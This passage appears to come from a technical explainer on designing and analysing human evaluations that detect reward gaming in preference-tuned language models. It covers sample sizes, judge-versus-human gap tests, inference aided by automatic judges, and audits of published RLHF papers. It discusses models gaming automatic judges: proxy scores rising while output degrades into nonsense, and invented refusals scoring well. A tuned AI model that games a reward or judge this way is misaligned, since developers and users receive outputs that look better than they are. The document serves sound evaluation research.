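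Leaderboards often pair models of very different ability. Neighbouring checkpoints of the same model are likely to be much closer in ability, so a developer choosing between them should expect to need hundreds or thousands of judgments.

Translation researchers have long had this problem. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) examined 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, with about 1,200 human ratings each. For English to French, these evaluations could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points or more on a 100-point scale, but the median difference between systems was 1.2. They concluded that most of the budget was spent on comparisons that were declared ties.

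Some researchers consider much smaller studies sufficient. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, had annotators rank three models' summaries of 100 news articles from each of three sources. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller samples from each set. Samples of 50 always produced the same winner as the full set, so they concluded that 50 examples are enough.

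However, this shows only that the small samples resembled the larger one they came from. In one comparison the winner had 54 percent, which could easily be chance with 100 articles. By the formula, 50 judgments are enough only for win rates of about 73 percent or more. The results also depended on the question put to the annotators. One model won 21 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 overall, but 76 percent when annotators chose the summary that best captured the main details. Using more articles would not have shown which question was the right one to ask.

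Lee suggests a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin. In Lee's example, a pilot with 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56 percent, so the full study needs about 730. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that pilot runs from 42 to 70 percent, so the true win rate could be high enough for 66 judgments to suffice, or it could be exactly 50 percent. A pilot this small can identify a very large difference, but it can't be used to set the sample size for a modest one. It is safer to plan for the smallest margin that would change the developer's decision.

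Carefully chosen prompts might reduce the number of judgments needed. Lee found that, for the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on the Arena as on MT-Bench, which has 80 fixed questions (the median variance was 0.102 on the Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench). Lee concludes that curated prompts make differences between models easier to detect.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models, so the variance there includes disagreement among voters. MT-Bench has several votes per question, which average out some of that disagreement. Margins were no larger on MT-Bench, where the median was 0.285, although the pairs of models differed from those on the Arena.

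Lee also proves that when a difference is spread over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgments does substantially better than following the natural mix. If a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference, a short first round can find them, and evaluators can direct the remaining judgments to them. In Lee's simulations with existing votes, this approach did not help on the Arena and raised average power on MT-Bench only from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. It may work better for reward gaming, because evaluators can already use unusually high proxy scores to identify which prompts to look at.

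### Does the judge overrate the tuned model?

To detect gaming, the developer also needs to know whether the automatic judge favours the tuned model more than people do. The best way to find out is to have both evaluate the same pairs of answers. Suppose they evaluate 200:

| | People prefer tuned model | People prefer baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge prefers tuned model** | 93 | 35 | 128 |
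| **Judge prefers baseline** | 15 | 57 | 72 |
| **Total** | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The tuned model's win rate is 64 percent with the judge and 54 percent with people. The 150 pairs on which they agree add the same amount to both win rates, so the gap comes entirely from the other 50. Let $b$ be the 35 pairs on which only the judge prefers the tuned model, and $c$ the 15 on which only people do. If the judge and people favoured the tuned model equally often, these disagreements would split about evenly. *McNemar's test* measures how far they are from an even split:

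$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 2.83$$

This is well above 1.96, so the gap is significant. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs with a disagreement (0.25) and $g$ is the gap (0.10). The result is about 3.5 points, which gives a 95 percent interval from 3 to 17 points.

The human win rate alone would have been inconclusive, because its interval of 47 to 61 percent includes 50 percent. The paired test still shows that the judge rates the tuned model higher than people do.

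*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same kind of paired analysis when two models answer the same questions. If the judge and the raters evaluated separate samples of 200 pairs, the uncertainty in the gap would be about 10 points either way instead of 7.

Small gaps take many pairs to measure. With 25 percent disagreement, 200 pairs give an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, and reducing that to 3 points takes about 1,070 pairs. Detecting a true gap of 3 points with 90 percent power takes about 2,900 pairs.

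*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared a panel of three automatic judges with people on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model's win rate was 66 percent with the panel and 63 percent with people, and their verdicts agreed on 74 percent of the pairs. The paper took this as confirmation that the panel was reliable. But the interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +13 points, so the panel could have overrated the larger model by 10 points. (The published figures cannot all be exact, because 26 disagreements cannot produce a difference of 3, but any nearby split gives almost the same interval.)

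A gap between the judge's win rate and the human win rate can come from random rater error rather than gaming. Such error pulls the human win rate towards 50 percent, so a more consistent judge will report a higher win rate for any model that is better than the baseline. To allow for this, the developer can measure the gap for another model that people prefer to the baseline by a similar margin, but that was not tuned against this judge or a similar one. If the gap is much larger for the tuned model, rater error is an unlikely explanation.

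### More prompts or more raters?

Having three people rate each pair does not provide three times as much information, because verdicts on the same pair tend to agree. If each pair gets $m$ verdicts, and any two verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the win rate is larger than for independent verdicts by a factor known as the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose three raters each judge the same 200 pairs, and the correlation between their verdicts on a pair is 0.4. The design effect is 1.8, so the 600 judgments are worth about 333 independent ones. Even with unlimited raters, those 200 pairs would be worth only 200/0.4 = 500 independent judgments. Judging 600 different prompts once each would be worth the full 600. For two-way verdicts, the correlation is about the same as Cohen's kappa, so a developer can use the kappa from an earlier study with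 similar raters and answers.

If the developer treated the 600 judgments as independent, the margin of error would seem to be 4 points when it is really 5.4. The developer can avoid this mistake by averaging the verdicts on each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Taking the shared passages into account tripled the standard error. A human evaluation with several prompts from the same document or conversation needs a similar correction.

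Verdicts from the same rater are also related, because each person's tastes affect everything they rate. Suppose five raters give 200 verdicts each, and two verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of only 0.01. The design effect is about 3, so the 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 334 independent ones. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found in simulations that studies need larger budgets once the analysis accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. For a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. It is therefore better to have many raters who each do a small share of the work.

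If prompts are scarce, the developer can generate new answers to the same prompt for each rater. Miller shows that sampling several answers per prompt reduces the error from randomness in the answers, but not the error from the choice of prompts. He also warns against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between prompts. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature zero, which therefore suits an evaluation only if users will get answers at that temperature.

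Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget of ratings between items and raters (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025, *Forest vs Tree*). They built a simulator from five sets of human labels on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. The simulator generated answers from two models, one of which matched the human labels better, and the researchers checked which combinations of items and raters detected the difference. They tested budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

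The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure. When the measure was how often a model matched the majority label, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. When it was how closely a model matched the full range of human opinion, the best number was between 40 and 240. With a suitable number per item, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on every dataset for at least one measure.

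Korn and Welty (2026), summarizing this work for Google in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. Following that advice to measure an overall win rate would waste judgments, because the win rate is an average and does not depend on how opinions divide on each prompt. Many raters per item help show whether a tuned model splits opinion, and a small subset of the prompts may be enough for that. The study used only simulations, none of which covered direct comparisons between two answers.

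Evidence from real ratings supports using one rater per item. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators. They drew simulated studies from these ratings and checked how often two studies with the same design ranked the systems consistently. For the same total number of ratings, they recommend one rating per item over two. They also recommend giving raters equal workloads and having the same person rate every system's translation of a given text. Comparing two answers directly meets the last condition automatically.

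### How easily can a ranking change?

Even tens of thousands of votes may not separate two models that are almost equally good. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough for one version of GPT-4 to overtake another.

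In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. The leaderboard calculates all scores jointly with a Bradley–Terry model, so losing to a weak model can lower a strong model's score, even though neither vote compared the two leading models with each other.

Huang and colleagues changed the ranking by removing two votes, but they searched for the most damaging ones, so losing two random votes would not necessarily change it. Their result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Rankings based on automatic judges' votes were fragile too, as removing 9 of 49,938 votes changed the top model on an Arena dataset. On MT-Bench, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench's expert raters and carefully written questions may explain the difference, but its top two models may also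 have been further apart.

A direct comparison with a clear margin is much less fragile. If a tuned model wins 409 of 730 comparisons (56 percent), removing 37 of its wins would make the result no longer significant, and removing 89 would reverse it. A developer can report both numbers without special software.

Comparing several models raises the risk of a false positive, because each extra test adds another chance of one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5 percent level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19 percent of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4 percent.

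The same applies to a developer who compares five checkpoints with the baseline. Each test should then use a 1 percent significance level, which raises the number of judgments needed to detect a 56 percent win rate from 730 to about 1,030 per checkpoint.

### Can a judge replace some of the human labels?

An automatic judge can evaluate thousands of pairs cheaply, but its win rate may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of human verdicts to estimate the bias and remove it. The judge evaluates $N$ pairs, and both people and the judge evaluate another $n$ pairs chosen at random from the same source. Let $f$ be the judge's verdict and $y$ the human one, each 1 if it favours the tuned model and 0 if not. The estimated human win rate, in the form given by *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), is

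$$\hat{w} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \lambda f_i\right)$$

$\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the human win rate. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the judge's win rate plus the average difference between people and the judge. For example, if the judge gives the tuned model 63 percent on 5,000 pairs, and the human win rate is 10 points lower than the judge's on the 200 pairs that both evaluated, the estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is 53 percent. Any fixed $\lambda$ gives the right answer on average, because the two terms that contain the judge's verdicts cancel on average.

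The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with people's. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that chooses $\lambda$ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so it should be no worse than using human labels alone. If $N$ is very large, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the human labels alone, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. When the judge and people both favour each model about half the time, $\rho$ is twice their agreement rate minus 1. The table shows how many human labels each version needs, as a percentage of the number needed without a judge.

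| Agreement between judge and people | With $\lambda = 1$ | With the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 152% | 94% |
| 68% | 128% | 87% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 85% | 60% | 51% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% |

At 75 percent agreement, setting $\lambda = 1$ saves no human labels, while the best $\lambda$ saves a quarter of them. At lower agreement, $\lambda = 1$ is worse than ignoring the judge.

Agreement with Chatbot Arena voters is often in the lower part of this range. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched the human preference in 68 percent of comparisons on a public Arena dataset. Translation research has also found modest savings. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which control variates, a closely related method, saved at most about 20 percent under realistic conditions.

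Human labels can check for gaming only if they come from comparisons that include the tuned model's own answers. Suppose the judge overrates the tuned model by 10 points, but the developer estimates the judge's bias from an earlier model, which the judge overrated by only 2. The corrected win rate will still be 8 points too high, and the large number of judge labels will make it look precise.

The prompts that humans label must also be a random sample of the evaluation set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge may perform unevenly across an evaluation set, so a correction measured on easy prompts may not apply to hard ones. If the developer oversamples suspicious prompts, the correction needs the same prompt weights as the win rate.

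Reward gaming also reduces the number of human labels a judge can save. If the correlation between the judge and people falls from 0.84 to 0.61, as Akter and colleagues observed during tuning, the largest possible saving falls from about 71 to 37 percent of the labels. A developer who decides how many human labels to collect from the judge's agreement with people on baseline answers may therefore collect too few.

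### When can a study stop early?

Checking the result as judgments come in and stopping once it becomes significant raises the false positive rate, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold. If two models are equally good and the developer tests at the 5 percent level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of declaring a difference is about 14 percent.

One solution is to plan a few looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. With five evenly spaced looks, a significance level of about 1.6 percent at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 percent. Large differences then show up early, which leaves more of the budget for close comparisons. Wei and colleagues found that this approach could save 18 percent of the judgments in their translation data without reducing power. With three times the original budget, it made the evaluation up to 27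 percent more efficient.

Another solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the developer checks the results and whenever the study stops. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines confidence sequences with automatic judges and a way to choose which items people should check. The paper uses 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons to estimate how often a judge agreed with people, which was about 62 percent of the time. Its method needed 15 to 23 percent fewer human labels than the best alternative that also allows stopping at any time.

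This flexibility requires more human labels. The method took about 1,970 to produce an interval 7 points wide, while an ordinary 95 percent interval of that width takes about 740 if the sample size is fixed in advance. Planned looks are usually a better choice for a single comparison with a known budget. A confidence sequence suits a product team that collects ratings continuously and can't say when it will need an answer.

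### How can a study show that there is no difference?

A nonsignificant result does not show that two models are equally good. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered when detecting the likely margin would take more judgments than the study collected.

To show that any difference between the models is negligible, the developer needs an *equivalence test*. Before collecting ratings, the developer should choose a tolerance, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance on both sides. The interval is 90 percent because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each end.

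If two models are truly equal, the number of judgments needed for a 90 percent chance of passing is

$$n \approx \frac{2.71}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the tolerance. A tolerance of 5 points takes about 1,080 judgments, and one of 3 points takes about 3,010. Showing that two models are equal within 5 points is therefore about as expensive as detecting a 5-point margin.

The same reasoning applies to the gap between a judge's win rate and people's. If the judge and people give the tuned model the same win rate on 200 pairs but disagree on 25 percent of them, the 90 percent interval for the gap is about 6 points either way. The developer can then rule out that the judge overrates the tuned model by more than 6 points, but not by 4.

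A human evaluation that shows little or no gain can be evidence of gaming, even without an equivalence test, if it is precise enough to rule out the gain that the proxy score predicted. Suppose a judge gives the tuned model a win rate of 62 percent, but people prefer it in only 51 percent of 400 comparisons. The 95 percent interval for the human win rate runs from 46 to 56 percent, which rules out the gain that the judge reported. Rater error is unlikely to explain the gap, since an error rate of 16 percent would lower a true 62 percent only to about 58. With only 50 comparisons, the interval would run from 37 to 65 percent, which is compatible with both a real improvement and none.

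## How do published preference-tuning papers run this check?

Published human evaluations are usually large enough to confirm a big improvement but too small to separate two similar methods. Many also omit details readers need to judge them. Two audits from 2026 document these omissions across natural language processing (NLP) research, and a few preference-tuning papers show what conclusions a study of typical size can support.

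### What two audits found

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. In each paper, people evaluated generated text such as summaries, stories or dialogue. The team checked each paper for 20 details, including the instructions to raters, their pay and any measure of uncertainty. The median paper reported 7 of the 20, although the team counted even brief mentions.

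Among papers that gave a sample size, the median was 170 and sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040. The median number of annotators was three. About half of the papers with several annotators reported how well the annotators agreed. Only 9 percent of papers gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

A study of median size that collects one verdict on each of 170 comparisons will usually detect a win rate of about 62 percent or more. A true win rate of 56 percent would reach significance only about one time in three. Having three people judge each comparison, with agreement at a kappa of 0.4, would lower the detectable win rate to about 60 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because 22 percent of the papers used pairwise comparisons and the rest used ratings or other formats.

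Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this kind of research. Mei and colleagues used language models to sort ACL conference papers on long generated text, and report that the share with human evaluation fell from 66 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2025. Half of the papers the team read used an automatic judge, and a fifth of those used it for qualities that no person had rated.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. They had a language model extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. On a test set, the model matched the agreed human labels 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. Papers gave the number of annotated items for 86 percent of tasks, but mentioned annotator training for only 19 percent.

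They provided usable guidelines for 34 percent. Mei and colleagues found guidelines in about half of the papers they reviewed, but they counted guidelines of any kind, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted only those detailed enough for someone to repeat the task.

Papers that used people to evaluate a model consistently reported less about recruitment, pay, training and quality control than papers that used people to build a dataset. A reporting checklist introduced in 2022 does not seem to have solved the problem, since reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards.

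Neither audit is limited to preference-tuning papers, so the rates for those papers may differ. Researchers may also have carried out steps that they didn't report. The audits themselves contain measurement errors. For example, Mei and colleagues give their annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81 percent in one place and 73 percent in another.

### The human study behind DPO

Rafailov and colleagues included a human study in their 2023 paper on DPO, mainly to find out whether GPT-4 was a suitable judge. Volunteers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. One summary in each pair came from a model tuned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

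The DPO model's summaries beat the PPO model's in 58 percent of 272 human judgments. If those judgments were independent, the 95 percent interval is about 52 to 64 percent, which supports the claim that people liked the DPO summaries at least as much as the PPO ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won 47 percent of comparisons under a simple prompt and 54 percent under a prompt that included conciseness as a criterion, so the prompt's wording changed which method had the higher win rate. These comparisons do not show how much either method improved on the untuned model.

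The study also compared the PPO model with the untuned model. People preferred the PPO model in 57 percent of 122 judgments, while GPT-4 preferred it 68 or 73 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. Inconsistent raters could explain much of this gap, but GPT-4's figures alone would have made the benefit of tuning look much larger than the human judgments did.

### Two hundred examples from a whole training run

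Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tried to prevent over-optimisation by limiting how much reward an answer can earn. Their method, PAR, replaces the reward model's score $r$ with

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer from the starting model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better. It cannot exceed 1, so once an answer has a comfortable lead, a higher score brings almost no extra reward.

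The main experiment tuned Gemma2-2B and used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. With ordinary PPO, the proxy score kept rising while the judged win rate against the starting model collapsed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 0.1 percent for ordinary PPO and 70.8 percent for PAR. The next best method, which rescales rewards to between 0 and 1, reached 67.0 percent.

Two of the authors labelled 200 pairs of answers from a PAR model and its starting model. One preferred the PAR model's answer in 70.0 percent of pairs and the other in 71.5 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for the judge, GPT-5-nano. The two authors agreed on 78 percent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.53.

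The authors counted a tie as half a win in the win rates but as a separate category in this kappa. Recomputing kappa with every verdict treated as a win or a loss gives 0.47, which could look like an error in the paper. The published value fits if each author called a tie on about 6 percent of the pairs.

The labels support the claim that the PAR model's answers were better than the starting model's, at least in the two authors' judgment. The 95 percent interval for the first author's win rate is about 64 to 76 percent. But both authors had a stake in the result, and the account of the evaluation does not mention hiding the models' identities or the judge's verdicts from them.

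The check on the judge, GPT-5-nano, is less precise. The first author disagreed with it on 24.5 percent of the pairs, so the gap between the win rates from their judgments is uncertain by about 7 points either way. The judge could have overrated the PAR model by 5 points without the study showing it, but probably not by 10.

That limit applies only to the average over training, because Fu and colleagues drew the 200 pairs from all the checkpoints and reported them together. Suppose there were ten checkpoints with 20 pairs each, and the judge overrated the last two by 20 points but was accurate before that. The pooled gap would be only 4 points, which could easily arise by chance. About 60 pairs from the final checkpoint would usually reveal a 20-point gap.

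Late checkpoints deserve this attention because the paper's results suggest that high scores are the least reliable. The reward model's estimated probabilities followed DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. Fu and colleagues nevertheless suggest stopping training when the reward levels off, partly to reduce the need for outside evaluations. The pooled labels can't test that advice, but human win rates for each checkpoint could have.

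The human labels also don't test the comparison between methods. Nobody rated the ordinary PPO model, although its failure may be obvious from its output. When asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace, one such model began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". PAR's lead over the other successful methods is much harder to see, and the evidence for it comes entirely from DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The human check used a different judge and dataset, so we can infer little about that lead from it.

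### Two experts who had to agree

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for signs of reward gaming inside the model. They define the energy loss of a layer as

$$\Delta E = \lVert h^{\text{in}}\rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\text{out}}\rVert_1$$

where $h^{\text{in}}$ and $h^{\text{out}}$ are the lists of numbers that enter and leave the layer, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. In the last layer, this quantity rose during reinforcement learning, and it rose most on answers that GPT-4 had labelled as gaming. Their method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the energy loss moves away from that of the starting model.

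Two experts in language model alignment compared EPPO's answers with those from PPO with a KL penalty and from PPO with a length penalty, without knowing which model had written each answer. When the experts disagreed, they reassessed the pair of answers until they agreed. The table shows EPPO's win rates in percent, counting ties as half a win.

| Opponent and task | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
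|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, general instructions | 65.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| KL penalty, summaries | 65.5 | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| Length penalty, general instructions | 68.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 |
| Length penalty, summaries | 60.0 | 62.0 | 61.5 |

The experts favoured EPPO in all four comparisons, but always by a slightly smaller margin than GPT-4 did. The results don't include the number of pairs judged, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval or the smallest detectable difference. With 30 percent ties, a win rate of 60 percent is significant only if the experts judged at least about 70 pairs.

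The consensus procedure also hides how difficult the pairs were. Two experts would produce the same kind of table whether they agreed at once on 95 percent of pairs or on 60 percent. Saving their verdicts from before the discussion would have taken no extra work and allowed an estimate of rater error.

These comparisons support the claim that EPPO beats two other ways of limiting over-optimisation. They do not show that people prefer EPPO to the model it started from, because only GPT-4 judged that comparison. EPPO and the other two methods also optimised against the same kind of reward model, so comparing them with each other could miss a fault they share.

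Miao and colleagues ran a second human check that addresses gaming more directly. The two experts checked 200 cases from AlpacaFarm for specific faults such as needless refusals, repetition and irrelevant material. Their labels matched GPT-4's in 97.5 percent of cases. On 200 summarisation cases, their labels matched those from InfoRM, a method that flags answers with unusual internal representations, 95 percent of the time.

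High agreement is easy to reach when a fault is rare. If only 5 percent of the answers involved gaming, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the experts 95 percent of the time. The share of gamed answers the detector missed and the share of good answers it flagged would have been more informative. GPT-4 and the experts also used a description of known faults, so the check could not show whether GPT-4 would detect a new one.

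### A small check with the right baseline

Weng and colleagues had people and automatic judges compare a tuned model with its starting point, using only 150 pairs. They call the study a diagnostic check and state that they did not design it to have adequate statistical power.

The three annotators were unpaid volunteers recruited within the organisation. They called ties on between 34 and 47 percent of pairs, but when ties are counted as half a win, each annotator's win rate for the tuned model was between 68 and 72 percent. The win rate by majority vote was 71 percent, with an interval of about 66 to 76 percent. This is good evidence that tuning made this model's answers more appealing.

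Weng and colleagues report results for four tuned models, but people rated only one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The largest benchmark gain was in another model, Qwen3-4B, whose creative-writing score rose from 59.4 to 79.8 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A gain that large is a good reason to have people read the answers, given how well invented refusals scored on creative writing in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

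People also did not compare different versions of the reward. The full reward combines a prompt-specific rubric, an overall score and programs that check explicit requirements such as length. Adding those programs raised the average of three benchmark scores from 47.8 to 49.9, but the human study provides no evidence that people would notice the difference.

A benchmark can understate an improvement. The model that people preferred 71 percent of the time gained only 1.4 points on Arena-Hard, from 2.7 to 4.1. Arena-Hard's fixed baseline is strong, so a weak model can improve a lot and still lose almost every time. A direct comparison with the starting model is much more sensitive.

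### How small a difference could these studies detect?

The detectable win rates below assume 90 percent power and count ties as half a win. The figure for Fu and colleagues applies to a single rater, and the figure for Weng and colleagues applies to the majority verdict.

| Study | Comparisons | Opponent | Detectable win rate | Human win rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues (DPO) | 272 judgments | PPO model | 60% | 58% |
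| Fu and colleagues (PAR) | 200 pairs | Starting model | 61% | 70.0% and 71.5% |
| Miao and colleagues (EPPO) | Not given with the results | Two PPO variants | Unknown | 60.0% to 68.5% |
| Weng and colleagues | 150 pairs | Starting model | 60% | 71.0% |

A study of this size is usually large enough to show whether a strongly tuned model is better than its starting point, but ranking two good tuning methods takes far more data. PAR and its closest competitor won 70.8 and 67.0 percent of judged comparisons against the same starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, PAR would then win about 54 percent of direct comparisons with that competitor, and detecting a difference that small takes about 1,300 judgments.

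Few method papers could justify that expense for every pair of methods in a results table. A more realistic plan is to have people compare the new method with its starting model and its strongest competitor, and to state that the remaining rankings come only from the judge.

### Can theory or a low training loss replace raters?

Some evidence for a tuning method involves no raters because it assumes a correct reward. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how the answers in a preference dataset affect DPO. They assume an oracle reward, which always gives an answer's true quality, and generate preferences from it with a Bradley–Terry model. They show that including good answers more often strengthens the training signal.

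The analysis helps explain DPO, but it cannot rule out reward gaming because it assumes the preferences have no flaws that a model could exploit. If the preferences came from a flawed judge, the same mathematics would describe how quickly the model learns to match that judge's preferences.

One of the paper's results also explains why a low DPO loss is weak evidence of good answers. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers in the dataset:

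$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Multiplying the probability of every answer in the dataset by the same number leaves this difference unchanged. A model could therefore assign those answers a combined probability of 1 percent, assign the other 99 percent to nonsense, and have the same loss as a model that never writes nonsense.

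Real language models are unlikely to go that far, because what they learn about one answer affects similar ones. But a milder version is common. Kim and colleagues discuss likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both the preferred and rejected answers less probable. The lost probability moves to other answers, which may be better or worse, and there is no way to tell which from the DPO loss on the original pairs.

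Kim and colleagues recommend generating new answers during training and collecting preferences on them. This addresses the gap in coverage, but if an automatic judge supplies those preferences, it does not address the judge's flaws.

### What should a paper report?

The essentials do not take much space. Mei and colleagues describe their own annotation procedure in a single paragraph as an example, and the rest can go in an appendix. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend giving the details separately for every human task in a paper. For a human check on reward gaming, readers need:

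- the source and number of prompts, how the authors chose them, and whether any were used in training or to adjust the judge
- the two models, the checkpoint behind each answer, the sampling settings and the average answer lengths
- who the raters were, how the authors recruited, trained and paid them, and whether any were authors
- the exact question and instructions, the time per verdict, and what the raters could see, including sources, model names and the judge's verdicts
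- wins, ties and losses, the number of verdicts per pair, and agreement before any discussion, with the treatment of ties stated for each figure
- the smallest difference that the authors planned to detect, and a confidence interval that allows for repeated verdicts on the same prompt
- the judge's verdicts on the same pairs, with a count of each combination of human and automatic verdict, broken down by checkpoint
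- for prompts with ground truth, how often raters accepted wrong answers from each model
- the claims in the paper that rest on automatic scores alone
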